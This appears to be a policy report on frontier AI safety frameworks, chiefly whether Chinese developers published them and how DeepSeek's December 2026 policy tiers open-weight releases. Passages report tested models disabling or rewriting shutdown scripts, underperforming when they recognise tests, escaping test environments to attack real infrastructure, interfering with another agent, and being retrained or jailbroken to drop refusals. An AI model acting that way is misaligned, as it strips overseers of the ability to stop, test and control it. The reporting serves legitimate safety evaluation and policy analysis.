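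From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if it is covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have asked the Attorney General to report on dangerous developers that were smaller or behind the frontier, but legislators removed that provision.

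### Exempt developers that published anyway

Several developers that California's law probably doesn't cover have published frameworks. Magic and Cohere have too little revenue, and Naver has enough revenue but probably hasn't used enough compute. G42's known models were also trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOP. All four companies published their frameworks before any of these laws took effect. DeepSeek, which may also be exempt, has now published one too.

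None of the three well-funded start-ups is known to have published a framework, though all three have made statements of principle. Thinking Machines has said it will try to prevent misuse of its models and share its safety methods with other researchers. Reflection AI has promised to assess risks before releasing a model, and Safe Superintelligence says it will keep safety ahead of capabilities. Apple, which could easily afford the work, was not on METR's December 2025 list either.

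## Chinese developers without a framework, May 2024 to autumn 2026

Ten leading Chinese developers had no known framework at the end of September 2026. Three of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had promised one by signing the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and StepFun never signed, so the deadline in the commitments did not apply to them.

### Where each company stood

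The Future of Life Institute graded only three of the ten in its July 2026 index, for which it collected evidence until 3 June.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | July 2026 index | Framework by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed May 2024 | No framework, D- overall | None known |
| MiniMax | Listed February 2025 | Not graded | None known |
| 01.AI | Listed February 2025 | Not graded | None known |
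| DeepSeek | Not signed | No framework, F overall | None known |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No framework, D- overall | None known |
| ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, StepFun | Not signed | Not graded | None known |

The seven companies that the institute left out were also missing from METR's December 2025 list, and there is no firm evidence that any of them published a framework in the following nine months. DeepSeek published its policy in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public release.

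By the end of September, Z.ai was more than 19 months past the Paris deadline. It can't easily argue, as IBM could, that its models were too weak to matter. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release. At cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but well below the best closed American models.

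For safety frameworks alone, the index gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F. All three had signed the same Chinese industry commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Z.ai and Alibaba scored slightly higher because they have dedicated safety teams. The institute had given its reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules so that they would not judge the companies only by Western publication habits. The reviewers still advised all three to publish a full framework, and said deferring entirely to the government on extreme risks amounted to "complete passivity".

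### What Z.ai told the institute

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to complete the institute's survey. It described more safety procedures in its answers than in its public documents, but the institute cannot verify what companies tell it.

Z.ai chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" when asked about its framework. The institute wrote the multiple-choice answers, so the word "yet" is not evidence that Z.ai was planning to publish a framework.

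The institute also asked whether each company has a formal written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Z.ai said it has a policy that requires it to tell a regulator, but it did not choose the option of also informing the public. If the answer is accurate, Z.ai has an internal threshold that it hasn't published. OpenAI publishes its thresholds but told the institute that no written policy requires it to notify anyone when a model exceeds them.

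Z.ai also said it had all five of the emergency measures on the institute's list:

- It can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off particular abilities, such as web browsing.
- It held at least one live emergency drill in the past year.
- It has a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
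- It has 24-hour contacts at government agencies for specific risks, such as biology or cyberattack.

These measures are useful, but most help only after something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare such preparation to a fire escape and preventive measures to a fire-resistant building code, which a framework more closely resembles.

The institute also asked whether Z.ai had a plan for keeping much more advanced AI safe and under control. Z.ai said it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and many solutions were still uncertain. That would be a poor reason for withholding a framework, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions under at least as much uncertainty and have revised them since.

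Z.ai's safety team has ten or more technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as filters and defenses against jailbreaks. Magic's example suggests that a team of this size could have written a simple framework with a trigger for further tests, but running those tests would have required more or different staff.

### How often Chinese developers publish test results

A company without a framework might still publish thorough tests of each model. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked how often nine of the ten developers do this, leaving out only 01.AI. It reviewed 857 models that they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes the findings, citing Reuters:

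| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result published and matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. For 22 of the 31 models with a matched result, people could download or use the model before they could read the result.

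SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies might have tested their models privately. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results. The count therefore measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how much testing took place.

The percentages also depend on what counts as a release. A company might release one model in 40 sizes and versions and publish a full safety report on only the largest. If SemiAnalysis counted each version separately, that company would score 2.5%, even though it had disclosed the most important tests. A small model from 2021 also counts as much as a flagship from 2026. The published summary doesn't break the figures down by company or year, so it doesn't show whether disclosure has improved since the Seoul commitments, or whether Z.ai and MiniMax, which made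 a promise, disclose more than the seven that didn't. It also gives no equivalent figure for American or European developers.

Still, private testing and counting rules can't explain the whole result. Even if only one release in ten was important enough to need a safety report, about 86 models would have needed one, and the companies published matched results for at most 31. Regular reports on individual models therefore did not make up for the missing frameworks.

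### What Chinese rules and commitments ask for

Chinese developers worked under several national rules and voluntary schemes, but none of these is known to require a company to publish its own danger thresholds.

| Scheme | Date | Status | Who sets the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and assessment before release | August 2023 | Binding | The state |
| Industry safety commitments | December 2024, updated July 2025 | Voluntary | The company, with no duty to publish them |
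| National standard on basic security | April 2025 | Recommended | The state |
| Shanghai framework | July 2025, later version 2.0 | A model for others to adopt | Its authors |
| National AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | The state grades risks |

**Registration.** China's Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The national standard of April 2025 sets specific tests for these aims, with numerical pass marks, across 31 categories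 of risk.

This system is stricter than anything in American law in one respect, because a regulator must approve a public service before launch. But the assessment deals mainly with a model's output and its treatment of users, so a model could pass every test of political content and still help someone build a weapon.

Seventeen companies signed a set of commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before releasing them publicly and to keep testing them afterward. The updated version of July 2025, which five more companies signed, asks signatories to assess the risk that people will abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

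Two of the commitments come close to requiring a framework. One commits companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", and another commits them to disclose their safety governance measures. A company that combined the two could publish its baselines and say what it would do if a model crossed one. But a company can also keep both commitments by setting its baselines privately and publishing only a general description of its safety work.

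The SemiAnalysis figures are hard to reconcile with the spirit of the disclosure commitment, which also asks companies to inform the public of potential risks, for example in a model's documentation. They don't show that any company broke the promise to assess models before release, because a company could have assessed them privately.

The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western one. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. As a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protection and oversight. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release. One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names public benchmarks for testing a model's biological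 knowledge.

A company could therefore publish a framework quickly by announcing that it would apply these lines to its own models. It would still have to choose tests and decide who could stop a release, but most of the threat analysis already exists in Chinese and English. There is no firm evidence that any of the ten developers has adopted either version.

The first two versions of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The second, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

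National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, prepared the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with companies and research institutes under the guidance of the national internet regulator. The framework's preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that humans might be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of this process. It describes reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they recognized a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems.

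The third version also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. It grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it has spread, and matches responses to each grade. One chapter gives safety guidelines for model developers. But the grading scheme is national, and there is no firm evidence that the guidelines ask companies to publish their own thresholds.

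### Do state rules make a company framework redundant?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks when no American regulator checked a model before release. A Chinese developer already had to satisfy a regulator with detailed tests, so it could reasonably have seen a second set of rules as unnecessary, or as a source of conflict if its own thresholds differed from the official ones. Chinese companies also contributed to shared rules, with DeepSeek helping to draft the national standard on basic security and Alibaba the mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated content.

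The main objection is that the official rules don't cover frontier risks, where a framework would be most useful. The Future of Life Institute notes that the standard DeepSeek helped write doesn't mention these risks, and it found no binding national rule on how companies should identify or treat them. A newer official project also focuses on other risks. In July 2026, a research center under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Some robustness tests would be relevant to severe misuse because they include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but none of the six dimensions measures whether a model can help with a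 biological weapon.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain frameworks. They argue that a framework would fit into the first two phases of China's existing emergency system, prevention and monitoring. Their proposal suggests that existing rules do not already require these measures.

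The timing also weakens this explanation in Z.ai's case. The Interim Measures took effect nine months before Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. If Z.ai had thought the official rules made a framework redundant, it had good reason not to promise one. DeepSeek later published a policy while those rules were still in force, which also counts against the explanation.

### Are regulators the intended audience?

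A company might have thresholds and test results but share them with officials instead of publishing them. Z.ai's survey answers fit this possibility well, since its notification policy mentions only a regulator and its emergency contacts are at government agencies.

In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that the academy rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. Zhang and colleagues report that the other two were high risk. One of the academy's concerns was how often non-professionals got complete attack code from the models. Many Western frameworks have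 a similar concern about models helping novices. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so users don't know which models were dangerous, though officials may.

The government may also limit what companies say. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report from January 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. If that instruction also discouraged policy documents, DeepSeek might have had a framework that it didn't feel free to publish.

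This explanation is hard to test because it predicts private documents that outsiders can't see. Public disclosure of unwelcome results was also clearly possible, since Alibaba has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against instructions. As with Mistral, a private filing would not fulfill Z.ai's promise to publish, and users abroad who download GLM-5.2 could not get Z.ai's findings from a Chinese regulator.

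### Did the companies give catastrophic risk low priority?

A simpler explanation is that the companies cared more about building and selling models than about disasters that hadn't happened. The index gives some support for this. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got Fs for risk assessment and for planning for extreme risks, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Z.ai said its safety team worked on immediate product safety. Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public. In a rare public appearance for the company, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli warned that AI could shake society by taking over people's work, a serious concern that a framework doesn't address.

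National policy may have encouraged these priorities. Version 3.0 of the governance framework contains strong warnings, but it also calls promoting AI innovation the first task.

But some evidence suggests that these developers are not indifferent to the risks. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Zhang and Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. DeepSeek's reported tests for self-replication also suggest some interest in loss of control. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, but that is weak evidence of indifference if the government restricted what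 the company could say.

The two explanations, low priority and a focus on regulators, could both be true and reinforce each other. If officials ask a company mostly about political content, privacy and fairness, its safety staff will spend most of their time on those subjects and may have little to publish about weapons or loss of control. On this account, companies would start writing about severe risks once officials began to ask about them. Version 3.0 of the governance framework suggests that officials were becoming more interested in these risks by September 2026.

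The evidence for a focus on regulators is strongest for Z.ai, because it described its own policy. The evidence for Alibaba and DeepSeek is mostly indirect. MiniMax and 01.AI made the same public promise as Z.ai, but neither is known to have explained why it had not published a framework.

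## DeepSeek's policy and the Chinese release restrictions of late 2026

As far as the public record shows, DeepSeek was the first of the ten leading Chinese developers to publish a framework. Its "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" of 3 December 2026 sets rules for its future releases. Moonshot and MiniMax also announced restrictions in late 2026, but each company's announcement covered a single model.

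### Tests without filters

The four risks in the policy are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*. This includes cases where a model copies itself, resists changes to its goals or seeks power.

DeepSeek asks three questions about a model in each area: what it can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This distinction is useful for a model on DeepSeek's own servers but less reassuring for one that users can download and train to behave differently.

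The answer to the third question depends on how people get the model, since downloaded weights come without DeepSeek's server filters. DeepSeek therefore approves hosted and downloadable releases separately and tests any model meant for download in all four areas with the filters off.

A week earlier, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) had found that the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant tests without the filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to recognize shutdown tests as tests, so these rates may not hold in normal use.

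The model keeps the refusals it learned in training even when the filters are switched off. No published account of the policy mentions DeepSeek testing a version retrained not to refuse, so the company's test results could understate what a determined user would get from the model.

### One imagined model

In each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open models, which anyone can download, and with the leading closed models. A model weaker than the best open model is in tier L1. A model that matches or beats the best open model but falls short of the leading closed models is in L2, and a model that reaches the level of the leading closed models is in L3.

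Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model's dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no numerical limits.

| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 78 | 70 | 90 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 65 | 85 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 55 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 72 | 60 | 70 | L3 |

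The new model scores 65 on average, well below the closed model's 76. DeepSeek grades each area separately because an overall ranking would not show that the new model is at the frontier in one area.

DeepSeek could still offer this model through its website and its programming interface if the model passed the separate assessment for hosted services. The L3 grade restricts the release of the weights:

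1. DeepSeek compares the remaining risk with a red line, the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. It can publish the weights only if it finds a safety margin below that line and records it internally.
2. Suppose it finds no margin. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the options: pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.
3. DeepSeek retrains the model, and its loss-of-control score falls from 72 to 66. It is now in L2 for both loss of control and cyberattack.
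4. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must apply safeguards, giving priority to those that still work after download. It must also complete the unfiltered tests, consider releasing the model in phases, and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.
5. DeepSeek publishes the weights with a model card, which states that it assessed the model under the policy, summarizes the results and gives the reasons for release.

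If a rival had released an open model a month earlier that scored 80 for cyberattack and 70 for loss of control, DeepSeek's retrained model would have been in L1 in every area. DeepSeek could then have published the weights under its standard procedure, without the committee's approval, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks have a similar weakness, because they depend partly on what rivals release. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek does record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to each risk. Those records could reveal risk building up gradually over many releases, though an L1 grade does not require a red-line analysis.

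Concordia's results suggest this problem already exists. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested, which would apparently place the model in L1 for all of them. Yet V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities. V4 Pro's safety scores also fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defenses. Concordia concluded that a model with weaker dangerous abilities is not necessarily safer to deploy.

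### Does the policy count as a framework?

DeepSeek's rules for testing models and withholding weights meet the definition of a framework. METR had not assessed the policy by early December, but the table below compares what is publicly known about it with METR's nine common parts.

| Part | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Relative tiers, plus red lines |
| Security for model weights | Yes, in general terms |
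| Safeguards on deployment | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | None reported |
| Full elicitation in tests | Partly, with filters off |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Before release, no regular interval reported |
| Accountability | Yes |
| Procedure for updates | No specific procedure reported |

The biggest gap is that the policy has no fixed thresholds. The tiers move whenever another developer releases a stronger model, so nobody can predict which abilities will put a DeepSeek model in L3 next year. The red lines may be more stable than the tiers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from the second version of the framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory. But DeepSeek still decides how much help is too much in a category such as help with biological weapons.

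DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. If a red line were at 80 on some scale, remaining risks of 79 and 40 would both leave a margin. The model card must give key conclusions and reasons, so outsiders might learn that DeepSeek had found a margin but not how wide it was. 程 calls measuring the margin one of the policy's real tests.

Other companies' thresholds are also loose, and METR's list includes Nvidia, Cohere and Naver, whose documents have none. DeepSeek's document should therefore count under METR's rule. It is a borderline case under the stricter rule, which requires capability thresholds. Its tiers are thresholds with consequences, but they measure how a model compares with its rivals, not the harm it could do.

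The accountability rules are more specific. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. Yicai Global says they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. The committee is less separate, because members from the product and model teams help decide whether to publish weights their own colleagues built. 刘 doubts that companies will follow such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

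### What the other companies disclosed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

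This safeguard applies to one model. Unlike a server filter, it remains in place when somebody downloads the weights, although a user with suitable data could train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot also stated a more general aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim resembles a threshold, but it covers only one risk and has no required test or decision procedure. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could release the most dangerous open hacking model and still meet its aim.

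MiniMax released M4 on 3 December, the same day as DeepSeek's policy, according to 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命*. The model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known weakness, and it found and patched serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also chained vulnerabilities to escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and said it would offer them to a limited set of compliant research institutions in China.

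Anthropic made a similar split between Fable and Mythos, but under a framework. MiniMax is not known to have said in advance which results would lead it to restrict a model, or to have committed to treating its next model the same way, so its measures are also a safeguard on one model. When it released M4, MiniMax still had not published the framework it had promised as a Seoul signatory.

There is much less evidence about Alibaba and Tencent. Ma writes in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, that both have reportedly disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, but gives no model, date or rule for either. This is too little detail to count as a framework, or even to judge as a safeguard. Ma also praises Chinese companies for their responsibility, which is another reason to wait for the companies' own documents. Ma lists DeepSeek among the companies whose measures include delaying the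 release of weights, but doesn't name a model that DeepSeek has delayed.

### What might have prompted the disclosures

Several events in 2026 could have pushed these companies to act, but the sources explain a company's decision in only a few cases.

| Possible trigger | Date | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers | 2 August | Shared terms and risk areas |
| US–China summit | Late September | Timing only |
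| Third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework | September | Overlapping concerns |
| Draft Chinese export controls | October | Timing, and the limits on M4 |
| Outside tests of a DeepSeek model | Reported 28 October | Overlapping concerns |
| Stronger cyber abilities | Autumn | Companies' own statements |

**Cyber abilities** are the trigger with the best support. Moonshot gave them as the reason for filtering its data. MiniMax said that M4's attacks on its infrastructure led it to work on hardening its systems. Ma seems to imply that the attacks also prompted the restrictions, but does not say so outright. DeepSeek gives a broader reason. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reproduces the policy's opening, in which DeepSeek cites a large jump in model abilities and growing research on their potential for systemic harm.

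Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) adds that the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere.

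DeepSeek's definition of loss of control covers this kind of behavior, but none of the coverage says that Fangcun's results led to the policy. The results appeared only five weeks before the policy. If they prompted it, DeepSeek had to write the policy, set up a committee and get the policy approved in that time, which is possible but quick. Concordia was also testing a model whose number suggests a version from 13 August, so DeepSeek may have started its own work before Fangcun reported.

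China's draft rules, still open for public comment in late October, would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing was making clear that it could stop the flow of open models, but was not doing so.

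Moonshot announced its restrictions about a week after the draft appeared, but it must have decided to filter its data earlier, perhaps after a private warning from officials, because the filtering had to happen before training. The draft better explains MiniMax's restrictions, because MiniMax offered M4's withheld abilities only to institutions in China. It explains DeepSeek's policy less well, since the draft's reported AI provisions concern hacking and DeepSeek's policy also covers biology, manipulation and loss of control.

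DeepSeek's wording is close to the EU's. The AI Act ties "systemic risk" to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and IT之家 reports that DeepSeek's policy concerns systemic risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities". Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must also assess almost the same four risks as those in DeepSeek's policy, though the Code adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. The EU's AI Office selected the evaluator, Concordia, as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

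The shared language is suggestive, but it could have other sources. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as common names for the same thing, and it could have taken the terms from Concordia or from the research literature. DeepSeek hasn't signed the Code, and no report says that it wrote the policy to comply with EU law. MiniMax may face the same duties, since it says M4 uses 66 billion parameters for each token, and by the usual formula the model's training would pass the EU threshold after about 25 trillion tokens. MiniMax published no framework, so if EU law does apply to it, the law hasn't had the same effect on every Chinese developer it covers.

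Several other events happened around the same time as DeepSeek's policy, but none has been shown to have caused it. President Trump hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping, at a White House state dinner in late September. Ma reports that the two countries have agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, but does not connect it with any company's decision. The third version of China's governance framework warned in September about models that resist shutdown, a concern that also appears in DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek may have followed official guidance, or both documents may draw on the same research. In October the US government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, which gave the company a reason to look more trustworthy abroad, but DeepSeek has not mentioned this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 1 December that they would slow down to work on safety, but DeepSeek published its policy only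 two days later, too soon for the announcement to explain it.

DeepSeek was also raising money. In November, Yicai reported that 31 investors in a large funding round had become known. A year earlier, Digitimes had quoted Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, as saying that American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. The same article said Chinese companies kept their findings private to avoid damaging market confidence. If the reports of DeepSeek's earlier unpublished tests were right, the company was able to test for severe risks more than a year before it published a policy on them.

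## Whether releasing open weights delays a framework

Many of the developers that published a framework late, or never published one, release their model weights openly. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and the Technology Innovation Institute all do, and DeepSeek did for years before it had a policy. Open releases could plausibly delay a framework, but the publication record supports this only modestly.

### Why a framework is harder for an open developer

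Most of the safeguards that frameworks promise, such as filters, monitoring, account bans and withdrawal, work only while a model runs on the developer's own servers.

Users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to one of OpenAI's open models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and performed about as well as before on general tests.

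Suppose attackers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests. If the model refuses 90% of them and a filter on the server blocks 90% of the answers it gives, 10 get through. A downloaded copy has no filter, so 100 get through. If an attacker also trains the model to stop refusing, nearly all 1,000 get through.

A developer of open-weight models can try to remove a dangerous ability before release, as Moonshot did with hacking, but this may not achieve much. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data used to train its open model, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

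That leaves an open-weight developer with two main ways to write a framework. It can promise to withhold any model that crosses a threshold, which could be expensive because those may be its best models, the ones that attract users. Or it can set thresholds it never expects to reach, which invites criticism. It can avoid both problems by not publishing a framework.

This reasoning applies mainly to open-weight developers with strong models, because a company whose models are far below any reasonable threshold loses nothing by promising to withhold a dangerous one.

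### Publication rates by release strategy

The table groups the twenty signatories, plus Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, by how they released their strongest language model. It uses the release strategy each company had when it published its first framework, or at the Paris deadline if it hadn't published one. "Published" means the company was on METR's list in December 2025.

| Release strategy | Published | Not published | Share published |
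|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model open | Meta, Nvidia, G42, Cohere | Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, IBM, MiniMax, DeepSeek | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Strongest model closed, weaker ones open | Google, Microsoft, xAI | Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI, Alibaba | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Few or no open models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Naver, Magic | Inflection, Samsung, Baidu, ByteDance | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The rates rise as the explanation predicts, but the difference is small enough for one company to remove. If no other company in the table has published a framework since METR's count, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy raised the first row to 5 of 9, the same as the last row.

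Placing Cohere and Mistral in the first row required some judgement, because they let people download their strongest models but restricted commercial use. Without them, the first row would be 3 of 7 (43%), almost the same rate.

The order of publication supports the explanation better than the totals do. The first five frameworks came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic, none of which had opened its strongest model. Meta's was the first from a developer that had, more than sixteen months after Anthropic's. If the twelve publishers had appeared in random order, the chance that none of the first five would be an open developer is:

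8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 ≈ 0.07

A 7% chance is some evidence, but not strong evidence, especially as the first three publishers also shared a public concern about extinction from AI. When there was a fixed deadline, the open developers that published did so at about the same time as the others. Meta, G42 and Cohere published in the same nine days as Amazon and xAI.

Among companies with models near the frontier, the contrast between open and closed developers looks sharper, but it mostly disappears within each country. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI kept their best models closed, and all had published frameworks by December 2025. Of the strong open developers, Meta had published one, while France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek had not. Meta and the four closed developers are all American. In China, Baidu and ByteDance kept their best models closed and, like DeepSeek, had not published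 a framework.

### The four absentees

Mistral best fits the explanation that releasing open weights delays a framework. It builds large models, releases their weights and leaves safety controls to the businesses that use them. A framework would commit Mistral itself to deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

Z.ai fits this explanation less well. Its commitment to openness may help explain why it still had no framework in 2026. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reports that the company released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download it and use it commercially. But openness is a poor explanation for why Z.ai missed the Paris deadline, because at that time it offered its strongest model only through its own services and released open weights only for smaller ones. Z.ai has also said that it must notify a regulator if a model exceeds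 its threshold for unacceptable risk, so openness did not stop it from setting a threshold privately.

Alibaba was in a similar position. In January 2025 it released its strongest model, Qwen2.5-Max, only as a hosted service, while releasing the weights of other Qwen models. Promising to withhold its most dangerous models would have required little change.

The Technology Innovation Institute and IBM both release their strongest models, but those models were well behind the frontier, so promising to withhold dangerous ones would have required little sacrifice.

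### Open developers that published

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, uses both of the options that seem to make a framework unattractive. Meta promised to withhold high-risk models, but a model counted as critical only if it was "uniquely" dangerous, and Meta's models might never meet that test while rivals had similar ones.

Nvidia said it would restrict access to the weights of a model with frontier abilities, but that it was not developing one. DeepSeek's tiers also make a promise to withhold weights less restrictive, because the tiers move up as other developers release stronger models.

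Releasing open weights therefore seems to affect what a developer promises in its framework, though closed developers include some of the same provisions. Microsoft, for example, considers rivals' open-weight models when it rates a risk.

### OpenAI's open release

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, almost twenty months after it published its first framework. It used the existing framework to decide whether the release was safe.

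OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because testing it as released would have missed what an attacker could do with it later. This is a more demanding test than DeepSeek's, since DeepSeek is only known to have switched the filters off.

Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the framework's High level in both areas. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area.

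In biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek-R1 that could browse the web. OpenAI relied on such comparisons more than usual because it would have few ways to intervene after releasing the weights. It had not given the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

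OpenAI also got outside advice from METR (2025), which reviewed how the company had tested for harmful retraining but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

This case shows that a developer can follow a framework and still release open weights. It is weaker evidence about whether open releases delay a framework, because OpenAI was a closed developer when it wrote its own. OpenAI also did not release the weights of its strongest model. It was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High for biology, and kept it on its own servers.

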